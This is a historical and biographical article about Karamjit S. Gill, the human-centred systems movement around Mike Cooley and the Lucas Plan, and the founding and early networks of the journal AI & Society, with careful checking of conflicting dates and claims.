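# Karamjit S. Gill: his work on human-centred systems and the founding of the journal AI &amp; Society

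## Human-centred systems and Gill's early work at Brighton, to 1985

Karamjit S. Gill is Professor Emeritus at the University of Brighton and the founding editor of *AI & Society*, a journal that Springer started in 1986–87. He matters to the history of thought about artificial intelligence (AI) more for connecting people than for a theory of his own. From the early 1980s he brought together engineers, philosophers, sociologists, trade unionists and teachers to discuss what the new machines should be for. He came to that question through human-centred systems, a design tradition from the 1970s whose followers want machines to support and extend people's skill rather than replace it.

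Gill's early career is known mainly from editorials he wrote decades later, which disagree on some points. No reliable account of his education or first posts has been found, so this section begins in 1981, with a book and a project for children.

### Cooley, Taylorism and the Lucas Plan

The human-centred tradition began as a criticism of Taylorism, the "scientific management" that the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor developed around 1900. Taylor timed each step of a job, fixed the sequence and gave it to the worker as instructions, which moved all the planning to the office. He wanted the workman "told minutely just what he is to do", and thought any improvement the man made on his own would ruin the scheme.

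Mike Cooley (1934–2020), an Irish-born engineer and union officer at the British firm Lucas Aerospace, spent much of the 1970s warning that office work would be broken down and timed as factory work had been. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) argued that Taylorism had for a time made design offices better places to work, because it moved the thinking there from the shop floor. He expected expensive computers to end this. Employers who had paid for the equipment would want it in constant use, so the machine would set the designer's pace, and managers could divide the work into routine tasks and time them. Cooley thought this was predictable, because Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century inventor of calculating engines, had written long before that the division of labour works on mental as well as mechanical operations.

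Cooley's most vivid example is HARNESS, a software package for computer-aided design (CAD) in architecture that treated a building as a communication route. The computer stored a set of ready-made elements, and the architect arranged them along the route on a screen. The architect could not invent new elements, and Cooley compared the work to playing with Lego. He wrote that architects at a British Computer Society meeting had reported that colleagues who used such systems for two or three years then struggled to find ordinary design jobs, because employers assumed they had lost their skill.

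That is hearsay from one meeting, and it concerns what employers believed rather than what the architects could still do. Cooley's figures on fatigue are not much better supported. He cited a 1973 conference paper's finding that an engineer's design efficiency at a screen drops by 30 to 40 per cent in the first hour and by 70 to 80 per cent in the second, but he did not explain how this was measured. Other people in the field thought CAD would free designers. Arthur Llewellyn, a former director of the CAD Centre at Cambridge, held that computers should improve designers' ability to do creative work. Cooley agreed with the aim but doubted that industry would act on it. He also conceded that researchers had yet to establish whether deskilling was inherent in the methods or resulted only from their misuse.

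Cooley had made the case at greater length in *Architect or Bee?*, which his wife, Shirley Cooley, edited and first published in 1980. The title comes from a passage in *Capital* where Marx observes that a bee's cells would put many architects to shame, but that even a bad architect has the building in mind before the work begins. Cooley complained that HARNESS left architects with nothing to imagine, so that their work became like the bee's.

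In 1976 Cooley and other workers at Lucas Aerospace, who faced redundancies, drew up the Lucas Plan, a proposal to save their jobs by moving the company from weapons to products that people needed. They suggested solar heating equipment, artificial kidneys and transport systems that combined road and rail. Management rejected the plan, and in 1981 the company in effect dismissed Cooley. The episode did much to popularise the idea of socially useful technology, meaning technology that people choose and design to meet social needs.

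In *Architect or Bee?*, an editorial named after Cooley's book, Gill (2016) called Cooley the architect of the Lucas Plan and described the plan as a catalyst for the movements for democratic participation in Scandinavia and the humanisation of work in Germany. Both descriptions are generous. Cooley was a leading figure on the committee that produced the plan, but it was made up of shop stewards from the company's various sites. The West German government had started its own programme to humanise work in 1974, two years before the plan.

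### The turner and the joystick

Cooley's 1987 paper uses turning, the shaping of metal on a lathe, to show what a human-centred designer would do differently. The metal spins against a cutting tool, and toolroom turning is among the most skilled jobs in an engineering works. Since the Second World War, manufacturers had been replacing that skill with numerically controlled machines, which follow coded instructions on a tape. Engineers call writing these instructions part programming. In the conventional method, a programmer decides how to machine the part, then describes its geometry in symbolic commands that define and name points, lines and surfaces. The programmer builds the tool's path from this restricted vocabulary. Cooley saw this procedure as an attempt to put into the machine the intelligence that a skilled turner would have used at the lathe.

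The alternative came from David Gossard's doctoral research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1975. In "analogic" part programming, the machinist watches a moving display of the whole working area: the piece, the fixtures that hold it, the cutting tool and the tool's position. The machinist turns a crank or moves a joystick to cut the piece on the screen, with a read-out precise enough for real machining. The system takes the tool's path from those movements, so nobody has to describe it in symbols using a programming language. Cooley called this "part programming by doing".

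Both methods give the firm a machine that can repeat a sequence of cuts, but they differ in whose knowledge goes into the sequence. An experienced turner has a feel for how heavy a cut a piece will bear, and could probably not write it all down. This is tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words or rules. Symbolic programming can use only the part of the turner's knowledge that can be written as commands. With the joystick, the turner makes the cut directly, and whatever the turner knows about cutting goes into the movement.

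The case also illustrates human–machine symbiosis, which in this tradition means a division of work that combines human judgement with the machine's power to calculate. The turner judges and performs the cut, while the machine displays it, records it and repeats it exactly. Cooley used the word "symbiosis" cautiously. He traced it to the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote about "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, and objected to its apparent implication that design work could be sorted into creative and non-creative parts, with the non-creative parts given to the computer. Cooley saw this as a return to Taylorism, the separation of hand and brain. He argued that designers go back and forth between the figures and their own judgement, and that nobody can say in advance when judgement will be needed.

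If Cooley is right about that, a human-centred system has to leave the worker in charge of the whole task, with the computer available throughout. Designing such a system takes much more than listing which tasks go to the worker and which to the computer. In his 2016 editorial, Gill attributed the idea of a symbiosis of human judgement and machine calculation to Cooley but left out Cooley's reservation, which is a pity because it is the most interesting part of the idea.

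Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, had built a system on similar lines for intellectual work. His program helped engineers design control systems, the mechanisms that keep a machine or a process steady. From its displays, the designer could judge how stable the system was, how fast it responded and how sensitive it was to disturbances. The designer could also use them to find ways to improve poor performance. Rosenbrock saw "a loss of nerve" in the alternative approach, in which software writers codify what existing designers know and reduce it to a series of simple choices, so that someone with less training can do the job.

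It is hard to say how well the turner's system would have worked in a factory, because Cooley reported no trial of it and no comparison with symbolic programming in cutting times, errors or costs. Large companies and funding bodies had shown little enthusiasm, which he attributed entirely to politics. That seems hasty, because a curved surface that exists only as an equation is easier to specify in symbols than to trace by hand, and a firm that made many such parts might have preferred the symbolic method for that reason alone. By the time he wrote, the European Economic Community was funding a bigger test, with £3.8 million over three years for nine partners in three countries to design a human-centred manufacturing system. Danish teams worked on the design software, German partners on planning and British partners on manufacturing.

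Cooley applied the same thinking to AI. The commercial hope of AI in the 1980s was the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules. Cooley pictured expertise as a core of facts that rules can capture, surrounded by tacit knowledge, intuition and imagination, which he held that designers could not or should not reduce to rules. He described a medical system, then being developed in London, whose designers wanted the general practitioner to see the assumptions behind its advice. It would also offer doctor and patient several treatments to discuss instead of a single best answer.

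### CAAAT, a theatre for children

Gill came across these ideas in the summer of 1981, when someone at a University of Sussex summer school introduced him to *Architect or Bee?* He has since described the book as central to his journal's development. That same year he launched his own project at Brighton, a few miles away. Gill does not say which came first, so it is unclear whether the book inspired the project.

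Gill's early work took place at Brighton Polytechnic, one of the public colleges that taught applied and professional subjects alongside the universities. It became the University of Brighton in 1992, and Gill's later editorials use the new name even for events of the 1980s. *Arts and Manufactures in Britain*, the university's history of its art school, uses the old name for the 1970s and lists the School of Art among the polytechnic's founding parts. Having an art school in the same institution may have made it easier to start a computing project that included a theatre.

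The project was the Computer-Aided Animated Arts Theatre (CAAAT). Gill and his colleagues wanted to design interactive tools for children with learning difficulties, drawing on art, media, language, visual literacy, science, robotics, speech and performance. The name suggests that the children made or acted in animated scenes, but in his later descriptions Gill does not say how many children or schools took part, describe any session, or report any measure of what anyone learned. His reference for the project is "Crisis and Creation", a 1984 chapter in a collection on the human effects of AI edited by Masoud Yazdani and Ajit Narayanan.

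Human-centred design grew up in defence of crafts such as the turner's, which badly designed machinery can destroy. These children, who find learning hard, are an unusual case because they have no trade to defend, but the designer's starting point is the same. The designer begins with what the person can already do, which for a child might be drawing, moving, speaking or pretending, and looks for a machine that extends that ability. Gill has said that CAAAT showed in practice what it means to be socially responsible and to design machines with a purpose. There is no reason to doubt that this was his intention, but he offers no evidence on whether the tools helped the children.

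### The SEAKE Centre and "Artificial Intelligence for Society"

CAAAT gave Gill the basis for something more permanent, a research centre called Social and Educational Applications of Knowledge Engineering (SEAKE), which he directed. He does not say when it was founded, but it was running by 1983. Knowledge engineers built expert systems by questioning specialists and writing down what they learned as rules. The centre was thus named after a practice whose aim conflicted with the human-centred tradition, which held that the most valuable part of expertise could not be turned into rules. A research network on computers in education, led by David Smith, brought the centre a related interest in how computers affect the way people acquire knowledge.

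Gill kept to this position, and in a list of the founding ideas of human-centredness published later, he called tacit knowledge a cornerstone of the philosophy. Other scholars still use that list. *Digital cultural heritage standards* (2022), a paper on how libraries should digitise old collections, uses it as a guide on the grounds that librarians and curators hold generations of scholarly knowledge that software should draw on rather than displace.

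SEAKE ran annual workshops and conferences under the title "Artificial Intelligence for Society". By Gill's account, the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett chaired the first, at Brighton in 1983; elsewhere Gill says Dummett co-chaired it with Margaret Boden, who worked on the philosophy of AI at Sussex. The participants included Alan Bundy, an AI researcher from Edinburgh; the Italian sociologists Massimo Negrotti and Achille Ardigò; the economist Swasti Mitter; Richard Ennals, who came from government research policy; and Narayanan, Smith, Satinder Gill, Bob Muller, Janet Vaux and Mahesh Uppal. The group was varied for a computing conference at a polytechnic, and Gill later recruited all of them to the boards of his journal.

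Wiley published the book of the conference, *Artificial Intelligence for Society*, in 1986, with Gill as editor. Booksellers describe it as a critical examination of AI and information technology, and of how little anyone had applied them to the problems of a technological society. The contributors wrote for readers without technical training and reported practical experience as well as opinion. They also considered whether human knowledge is universal, and so whether a system that works in one society will work in another. In one chapter, P. Mitter asks whether AI should take culture into account.

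The chapter closest to the Lucas Plan is by Ennals, who then worked at Imperial College London and in the directorate of the Alvey programme, the British government's scheme for research in advanced computing. Ennals (1986), in *A way forward for advanced information technology*, borrowed the rhetoric of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, and called for a Strategic Health Initiative in its place. He wanted the state to bring together medical science, advanced computing and social administration to improve health care. He expected this to benefit the economy as well as patients, and thought it would attract good people because researchers prefer projects they believe in and do not choose their work for money alone. His proposal for a national research programme was much the same as the one the Lucas workers had made for a single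 company.

The sources disagree about the date of the conference. Gill's 2016 editorials place it in 1983, but *A tribute to Richard Ennals* (2025), signed by the founding editorial team of *AI & Society*, refers to "1985's conference" and connects it with the health proposal. There were probably two meetings. SEAKE held such events every year, so a second one under the same title in 1985 would not be unusual. The subject of Ennals's chapter also supports the later date. A British answer to Reagan's plan, in the same rhetoric, makes more sense in 1985 than in 1983, since Reagan announced the plan only in March 1983 and the office that ran it dates from 1984.

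But Gill says that the book grew out of the 1983 proceedings, and Ennals could have written or rewritten his chapter at any time before the book went to press. The tribute, written forty years later, may also give the wrong year. No programme or announcement from the time has turned up to settle the question. Library and university records confirm the book's publisher, its date and Ennals's chapter, but the list of who came to Brighton in 1983 comes from Gill's memory.

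## The founding of AI &amp; Society, 1985 to 1987

In 1985 Gill took a sabbatical year from Brighton to work with Cooley at the Greater London Enterprise Board (GLEB), and the journal grew out of that year. The Greater London Council, which Labour had won in 1981, set up GLEB to put public money into local firms and jobs. Cooley, who had recently left Lucas Aerospace, headed its technology division. Gill's editorial describes Ken Livingstone, who invited Cooley, as London's first Labour mayor, but Livingstone led the council in 1981 and London had no elected mayor until 2000. The mistake is small, but the editorial is the main source for the founding, so its dates should be checked against other records where they survive.

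### A year at GLEB

Cooley's main creation at GLEB was the Technology Networks, which he set up with universities, trade unions and community organisations. The networks ran workshops where Londoners with an idea for a useful product could find machine tools and technical advice. Some networks served one part of the city, and others covered a subject such as energy or transport. The universities and polytechnics had equipment and engineers that few local people had access to, while unions and community groups knew what their members needed and which skills were going unused.

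Gill does not describe his own work at GLEB, but he lists the people he met through Cooley. They included Howard Rosenbrock, the Manchester control engineer, and Martin Corbett from Britain; Peter Brödner and Felix Rauner from Germany; Lauge Rasmussen from Denmark; and John Palmer, a journalist on the *Guardian*. GLEB, a London investment board, probably had links with the German and Danish researchers through the European project to design a human-centred manufacturing system. Cooley reported that GLEB was the project's prime contractor and coordinator.

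Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the Greater London Council at the end of March 1986, while Gill was still on sabbatical. GLEB continued to operate, and Cooley still gave it as his address in 1987.

### The American visit

Cooley also sponsored a research visit to the United States and introduced Gill to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, the first chatbot, in the mid-1960s, and later became one of the best-known critics of his own field. His views often put him at odds with its other pioneers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not hand certain decisions to computers, however capable the machines became. The book's subtitle, "From Judgment to Calculation", became something of a motto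 for Gill's journal, and Gill and Cooley both used it as a title in the journal's 2007 birthday issue. McCarty's *new publication* (2007), a message to an email list for humanities scholars, lists the issue's contents.

Weizenbaum introduced Gill to people who disagreed sharply about AI and automation. Marvin Minsky had co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, and Seymour Papert had worked with him there and developed the Logo programming language for children. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had argued since the 1960s that AI researchers would fail because human skill does not consist of following rules. David Noble, a historian, had studied how American managers used numerically controlled machine tools to take control of work away from machinists, a change that also worried Cooley. Terry Winograd of Stanford had written a well-known early program for understanding English and then come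 to doubt the approach behind it. Gill also met James Finkelstein in New York and Derek Partridge in New Mexico, and Margaret Boden put him in touch with the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Weizenbaum's introductions also led Gill to Bob Lawler, who organised a seminar for him at the MIT Media Lab. Gill says that the plan for an international journal called "Knowledge and Society" took shape at that seminar, and that Weizenbaum and Minsky both supported basing it in Europe.

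Minsky's support is surprising because he stood for much of what Weizenbaum attacked. But encouraging a visitor who wanted to start a journal on another continent took little effort, and it does not show that Minsky shared the visitor's views. Gill has elsewhere traced the idea to the 1983 conference in Brighton, where participants discussed a humanistic forum on AI as an alternative to research that treated thinking as computation. Both accounts can be true if the participants in 1983 discussed a forum of some kind and the plan for a journal came from the seminar.

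### Springer and the title

Back in London, Gill took the proposal to Cooley, who agreed to support the journal if it concentrated on human-centred science and technology. They approached several publishers, and only Springer responded well. Their contact there, Jamie Cameron, had been at Wiley when it published Gill's conference book, and had since moved to Springer as managing director to set up its London office. He wanted to mark the move with a new international journal on technology and society.

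Cameron proposed the title *AI & Society* in place of Gill's "Knowledge and Society" and accepted Cooley's subtitle about human-centred systems. Gill does not say why Cameron preferred the new name, but a publisher would have had a commercial reason, because governments and companies were spending heavily on AI in the mid-1980s and "knowledge" was a vaguer term. The change also gave the journal a narrower subject than Gill had planned.

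No record from Springer or Cameron confirms this story. The copyright line on Cooley's paper in the first volume names Springer-Verlag London Limited, so the London office published the journal, which is consistent with the story.

The original subtitle is less certain. In the editorial about Cooley, Gill gives it as "Journal of human-centred systems". In another editorial from about the same time, he writes that it was a journal of machine intelligence in the 1980s and became a journal of human-centred systems only in the 1990s. The heading on Cooley's paper has the journal's title but no subtitle. Cooley may have proposed a subtitle that Springer adopted in another form, or Gill may have been describing the journal's focus rather than quoting its cover.

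### The founding boards

Cooley became the founding chairman of the board, and Gill edited the journal. They filled the boards with people Gill had met at the Brighton conference, at GLEB and in the United States. The 1983 group from Brighton included Michael Dummett, Boden, Alan Bundy and Ajit Narayanan. Gill had met the engineers and people who studied working life at GLEB, and Weizenbaum, Dreyfus, Winograd and Dennett in the United States.

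Gill's lists of the founders do not quite agree. One of them, read literally, puts everyone he met in America on the boards, including Minsky, Papert and Noble, but a shorter list leaves those three out. The shorter list also counts the Swedish researcher Bo Göranzon as a founder. Gill says elsewhere, however, that Göranzon first came to see him in Brighton because of the interest in tacit knowledge in the journal and the conference book, which suggests the journal already existed. There is a little more evidence for Bob Muller, one of the Brighton group. The title of a memorial piece in the journal, *Celebrating the first anniversary of death of the founding member*, listed under his own name as Muller (2002), identifies him as a founding member of the advisory board.

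If the longer list is right, the boards included old opponents such as Papert and Dreyfus. In 1968 Papert had written an MIT memo about Dreyfus's work, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Gill seems to have wanted AI's builders and critics to argue in the same journal, with engineers such as Rosenbrock describing what happened when the machines reached a factory. He would hardly have invited Papert, or Bundy, who believed in building intelligent programs with formal logic, if he had wanted a journal of protest against AI.

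The Americans on the journal's board may have lent only their names, though, as many academics do. Gill does not describe them reading submissions or attending meetings. The journal's writers in its first two years certainly included Cooley, Richard Ennals and Rosenbrock, all of whom lived in Britain.

### Two claims to question

Gill has said that the journal's title reflects two ideas he and his colleagues thought needed questioning in the 1980s: the exaggerated promises of AI's leading enthusiasts, and politicians' claim that there was no such thing as society.

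The promises mostly concerned expert systems. In *A tribute to Richard Ennals*, the founding editorial team recalled the assumption that a single exact language could describe the world, and that a computer could hold an expert's knowledge once someone had written it in that language. Schools and companies could then do without many of their expensive teachers and specialists. The editors made the usual human-centred objection about tacit knowledge, and recalled a joke of the time that defined AI as "those bits of Computer Science which do not quite work yet". Their timing was good, because the market for the specialised computers that ran many AI programs collapsed in 1987 and commercial enthusiasm for expert systems soon faded.

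The dates don't fit Gill's account of the political claim. Thatcher's famous words come from an interview that *Woman's Own* published in October 1987. By then Gill and Cooley had agreed the title with Springer, and the first issue had appeared. The conferences that Gill also describes as a response to the slogan had begun four years before the interview. He may be using the phrase as shorthand for the politics of the whole decade, and somebody who was working at GLEB when the government abolished its parent council had good reason to feel strongly about those politics. But the words cannot have prompted the title, which in any case was Cameron's suggestion.

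### 1986 or 1987

Gill gives July 1986 as the launch date of AI & Society, and its editors now describe it as "Established in 1986". Other evidence points to 1987. Kingston University's record of Ennals's *Socially useful artificial intelligence* (1987) places the paper in volume 1, issue 1, and dates it July 1987. The University of Edinburgh gives the same month for Bundy's *AI Bridges and Dreams* (1987), which very probably appeared in the same issue. In their tribute to Ennals, the founding editors wrote that they had "survived since 1987". Gill himself, in another editorial, counted 28 years from the journal's inception to 2015.

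Most likely, Gill and Cooley founded *AI & Society* with Springer in 1986, and Springer published the first issue in July 1987. Because the months match, Gill may have misremembered July 1987 as July 1986. But his sabbatical ended in 1986, and an agreement with Springer that summer followed by a first issue a year later would be a normal timetable for a new journal.

The North American launch also took place in 1987, when Gill presented the journal in Seattle at a meeting of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group formed in the early 1980s out of concern about the military's reliance on computers. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) credits Weizenbaum and Winograd, both members of the journal's board, with founding the group. Winograd chaired the meeting with support from Doug Schuler, who later joined the journal's advisory board. Gill calls the meeting the group's annual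 conference in one place and a workshop in another. He probably means the symposium on the directions and implications of advanced computing that the group held in Seattle that July. If so, the American launch came in the same month as the first issue.

### What the first volume contained

Ennals's paper appeared on pages 5 to 15 of the first issue, and its title applied the language of the Lucas Plan to AI. He and his colleagues also started an AI for Society Club alongside the journal to put the idea into practice. Its members were to work in groups on social problems that the new techniques might relieve. The editors later admitted that gaps in understanding between AI specialists and ordinary citizens had limited what the club could achieve.

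Cooley contributed the paper that describes the turner and the joystick (pages 37 to 46). It opens by arguing that engineers generally regard a design as good if it reduces uncertainty. Because people are unpredictable, an engineer who follows this rule will try to leave them out of the system as far as possible. Cooley thought this was a mistake, because people are also good at dealing with events the designer had not foreseen.

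Boden took a more hopeful view of AI. *Artificial Intelligence: Cannibal or Missionary?* (Boden, 2007), which the journal reprinted for its birthday issue, began with the common fears that people would misuse AI, lose their jobs to it and be dehumanised by it. Boden argued that AI could have the opposite effect on our view of ourselves by teaching respect for the power and complexity of the human mind. She worried that members of the public would see a program that appeared to have common sense and credit it with far more ability to reason than it had. She wrote that people should know the limits of such programs and should not hand over human responsibility to them.

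Boden's subtitle plays on an old puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Her references include a 1980 paper by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who used the puzzle to show how much people take for granted. Nobody who hears it suggests walking to a bridge upstream, but a program can't exclude this unless someone gives it a rule for ruling out things the puzzle doesn't mention. A program that solved the puzzle could look sensible and still lack a child's common sense, which is very close to the danger Boden had in mind.

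*AI Bridges and Dreams* (Bundy, 2007), also in the birthday issue, was adapted from a lecture Bundy gave on accepting an award in 1986. He compared building expert systems to building bridges. He argued that applied AI could bring social benefits but needed basic research, with a central place for logic, just as structural engineering needs its theory. He wanted governments to fund that research. Bundy's paper fits the human-centred label least well. He and Cooley both called for better engineering, but Bundy expected it to come from better theory about programs, while Cooley looked to the skills of the people who would use them.

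A paper's inclusion in the birthday issue does not prove that it came from the first volume. The issue's section of early work also includes Narayanan's short "AI and Accountability" and Rosenbrock's "Engineering As An Art", and dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Rosenbrock's paper in the last issue of 1988. Boden's paper probably does date from the journal's beginning, since the latest works it cites are from 1985. By 1988 the journal was quarterly and had widened its range to include papers on military strategy in American computing, women in AI, and the rights of defendants judged with the help of an expert system.

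Gill's own writing in the first volume is harder to trace. Ennals's paper starts on page 5, so an editorial may have come before it, and Gill would normally have written that as editor. It is unclear whether he also contributed a paper.

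## Research networks and book series, 1988 to the early 2000s

### Stockholm, 1988

The journal's first international network began in Sweden. Bo Göranzon and Ingela Josefson, who studied the effects of computers on skilled work, led a European research group on language, culture and AI. Gill says they came to see him in Brighton while planning a conference on the same theme. Josefson's paper "The Nurse as an Engineer" had appeared in the journal's second issue, in 1987, so they were probably in touch by then.

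The conference took place in Stockholm in May and June 1988. Göranzon says more than 300 researchers and practitioners from over 15 countries attended, from fields as varied as technology, philosophy and literature. The Swedish Center for Working Life initiated it, building on a project about AI in the professions that was part of COST 13, a European Commission research programme. Gill took part, along with Cooley, Hubert Dreyfus, Richard Ennals and others from the journal, but he did not organise the conference.

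The network brought the journal a philosophical argument for tacit knowledge, which Cooley had defended mainly with examples. The argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the philosopher Kjell Johannessen took up its theme in "Rule Following and Tacit Knowledge", published in the journal's last issue of 1988. People can always misapply a rule. A second rule about how to apply the first doesn't help, because somebody has to apply that one too. At some point a person must know how to go on without another rule, and people learn this from practice and example. If that is right, a knowledge engineer can spend years writing down an expert's rules and still leave out the skill of using them. A builder of expert systems could answer that a computer executes its rules without having to interpret them, and that only testing can show whether the results are good enough.

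Springer published five books connected with the conference. Göranzon edited the first with Josefson and the next three with Magnus Florin. He wrote the fifth, a set of case studies, himself. Satinder Gill, from the original Brighton group, worked as a researcher on the 1990 volume. Several contributors to the 1991 volume had also taken part in a seminar that met regularly at Stockholm's Royal Dramatic Theatre.

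### The Japanese delegation and the FAST programme

In 1989 the SEAKE Centre held a symposium, chaired by Cooley, to explore joint work between European and Japanese researchers on human-centred systems. By Gill's account, Japan's foreign ministry sponsored the visiting delegation, led by Yuji Masuda and Fumihiko Satofuka, who both later joined the journal's boards.

Only Gill describes the symposium, but his publications from the following years confirm the Japanese connection. In 1990 he wrote a summary of European human-centred research for NTT Data, a Japanese computer services company. He contributed a chapter to *Human Centred Systems in the Global Economy*, which Masuda edited for Springer in 1992, and he gave a paper at an NTT Data workshop in Tokyo in January 1995.

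Gill says that the symposium led to a European–Japanese collaboration under FAST (Forecasting and Assessment in Science and Technology), a European Commission programme that studied the long-term effects of technology. FAST researchers used the term "anthropocentric systems" for human-centred production, by which they meant factories where groups of skilled workers would plan much of their own work and use flexible machines to do it. In his 1991 report for the programme, Werner Wobbe called such systems "a strategic issue for Europe". Cooley's 1990 report for FAST was about European competitiveness. He presented ideas close to those of the Lucas Plan to the Commission as a way for European industry to keep up with its rivals, which was probably the only way to get funding for them.

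In 1990 and 1991, FAST published studies of the prospects for anthropocentric systems in Britain, Denmark, France, Ireland and West Germany. Those dates may help explain why Gill placed the programme in the 1980s when writing in 1996, but in the 1990s when writing twenty years later. He contributed a chapter on education and social innovation to a 1993 FAST volume on the future of industry. There is less evidence of a Japanese side to the programme. None of the country studies that Gill cites is about Japan, and he gives no budget or list of partners for the collaboration.

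Gill says the European Union supported a postgraduate research network on human-centred systems in the 1990s. He mentions it once, without naming a university, a student or a result.

### The national traditions

In *Human Machine Symbiosis*, Gill (1996) presented human-centred design as bringing together three national movements. The British movement, socially useful technology, was mainly about products, while the German movement for the humanisation of work and technology was about jobs. The West German government paid for experiments in making work healthier and less monotonous, and new machines had to fit that aim.

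In Scandinavia the main issue was who made the decisions. Researchers there worked with trade unions on what they called the collective resource approach, in which union members built up enough technical knowledge of their own to bargain over new systems and help design them.

Gill treats these three aims as parts of one philosophy, but one can be met without the others. A company can make missile assembly pleasant and varied, and a workforce can vote for a system that takes the skill out of someone else's job. Cooley's circle wanted all three aims at once, and Gill does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

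In an editorial written about twenty years later, Gill added a fourth strand, the "Italian tradition of empathy", without explaining what it meant for technology. His most concrete Italian example, in a paper from about 2000, is Emilia-Romagna, the region around Bologna, where networks of small artisan firms used new computing technology. The example has little to do with empathy. Its lesson for designers would be to help small producers share knowledge and work together while staying independent.

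### "The Foundations of Human-centred Systems"

Gill's long opening chapter in the 1996 book is his main attempt at a theory. He starts by asking what research in science and technology can do about social vulnerability, environmental risk and people's growing dependence on technological systems. He traces these problems to a "mechanistic" way of thinking with three parts. The first is Taylor's belief in a single best way to do any job. The second, the "sameness of science", is roughly the assumption that scientific knowledge is the same in every culture. The third is the dream of an exact language, which the journal's founders also blamed for exaggerated hopes for expert systems.

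Gill defines the human-centred tradition as one that moderates science and technology by bringing in considerations such as human purpose, diversity, participation and ecology. His choice of "moderates" shows that he was not against science. But the definition is more a list of good things than a test, so it would be hard to use it to decide which of two hospital record systems was more human-centred.

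The book's other core ideas are easier to apply, especially that a system should be a tool rather than a machine. Someone using a tool decides what to do next and can put it down, whereas a machine, in this sense, has its own sequence of operations that the worker has to keep up with. A computer can be either, depending on the software. Cooley's turner with a joystick is using a tool, while the architects who worked with HARNESS were much closer to serving a machine.

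Gill also broadened Cooley's idea of symbiosis, using the word for the relation between "objective" and tacit knowledge as well as the one between people and machines. A few years later, in *Knowledge Networking in Cross Cultural Settings*, he argued that a "causal" view of technology separates the two kinds of knowledge and produces machines to which people must adapt, while a "purposive" view keeps them together and produces machines that adapt to people.

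He took the contrast between cause and purpose from Howard Rosenbrock, who published *Machines with a Purpose* in 1990. Rosenbrock started from the observation that physicists can often describe the same events either way. For example, they can calculate a light ray's path from what happens to it at each point or from the principle that light takes the quickest route, and they get the same path. Rosenbrock concluded that science does not force engineers to see the world, or the people in it, as mere mechanism.

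That makes Gill's version look too strong. If the two descriptions are equivalent, an engineer who thinks in terms of causes can still design a good tool. Taylor's factories also had a purpose, which was to get more work out of people under management's control. The real disagreement is about whose purpose a system should serve, and the Scandinavian unions answered that more directly than the philosophy of science could.

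In the chapter, Gill asked designers to work with the people who would use the system, and he drew heavily on Scandinavian research for the methods. In cooperative prototyping, designers build a rough version early, watch people try it on real tasks, and revise it to address what goes wrong. This brings out tacit knowledge that an interview would miss, since workers who can't explain a skill can usually tell when a tool interferes with it. In a future workshop, a group criticises its present situation, imagines alternatives, and then works out which ones it could carry out. Gill also cited a Danish study of a prototype electronic sketch pad by Lauge Rasmussen and a colleague. He had met Rasmussen through Cooley.

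These methods suit a factory or an office, where designers can meet the users. They are harder to apply to software made for millions of strangers, which was a growing share of all software by 1996.

### The Springer series

Gill says he edited a Springer book series called Human-Centred Systems, and that it brought the journal new readers and authors from the arts, theatre and language. Library records show two series names. *Artificial intelligence, culture, and language* (Göranzon and Florin, 1990), one of the books from the Stockholm conference, was part of the "Springer series on artificial intelligence and society". *Human Machine Symbiosis* (1996), a 480-page collection edited by Gill, was part of a series called "Human-centred systems".

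The library record for the 1990 book lists no series editor. Gill probably edited that series too, since its title is almost the same as his journal's and the same London office published it. Members of his boards wrote or edited other Springer books of the period, which may also have belonged to the series. Rosenbrock edited a 1989 account of a project to design human-centred manufacturing technology. Ennals's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Institutions* and *Crossing the Border*, by Martin Corbett, Rasmussen and Felix Rauner, both appeared in 1991. The exact years when each series began and ended are uncertain.

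### The EU–India network

The best-documented network is the EU–India Cross-Cultural Innovation Network, which Gill coordinated in the late 1990s. Its five European partners were Brighton, the University of Wales College in Newport, a labour research institute in Bologna, the Technical University of Denmark and the technical university in Aachen. Its four Indian partners were the University of Delhi, NISTADS (a science and technology studies institute in Delhi), Punjab Agricultural University in Ludhiana and part of Gujarat University in Ahmedabad.

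The European Commission supported the network, as two of the partners later acknowledged in print. The money very probably came from a scheme described in *EU-India Economic Cross Cultural Programme*, a notice from CORDIS, the Commission's research information service. The Commission approved the scheme in December 1995 and planned to run it for three years from February 1997, for networks with at least one Indian and two European members. Another CORDIS notice, *European Union and India seek further relations*, reports that 29 of 407 applications won funding in the first phase. Neither notice names Gill's network, but its title, membership and dates fit the scheme.

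Gill says the Commission invited Cooley to chair the steering committee of the "EU–India Cross-Cultural Programme". Gill may have meant his own network's committee rather than that of the whole scheme.

The partners wanted to compare how people in different regions develop new products and ways of working, and to find out which methods would succeed elsewhere. Gill lists the cases they planned to study. The Indian cases were Amul, a milk cooperative in Gujarat; SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, also in Gujarat; and the *Kisan Mela*, a fair in Punjab where farmers learn about new techniques. The European cases included the small firms of Emilia-Romagna and Aachen's links between university and industry. The partners also planned a shared database, joint training for doctoral students and, eventually, a "virtual university".

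They met in Brighton in September 1999 for four days of workshops and a conference. Participants distinguished "systems" models of innovation, which might work elsewhere, from "cultural" models, which could not be moved without their surrounding culture. They cited SEWA as a cultural model and doubted that it could work outside Gujarat. This was an odd choice, because SEWA had had sister organisations in other Indian states since the 1980s. The distinction is reasonable but of little use unless someone can tell in advance which kind a given model is.

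Anita Anand of the Women Media Centre in Delhi sent sharper comments. She pointed out that poor people in developing countries know a great deal about seeds, soil, food and textiles, and that researchers who study this knowledge often fail to share what they learn. She wanted a system for collecting it that would give power to the people it came from, though she thought that even traditional wisdom needed updating. Her comments extend the human-centred argument about the turner's skill to farmers and weavers.

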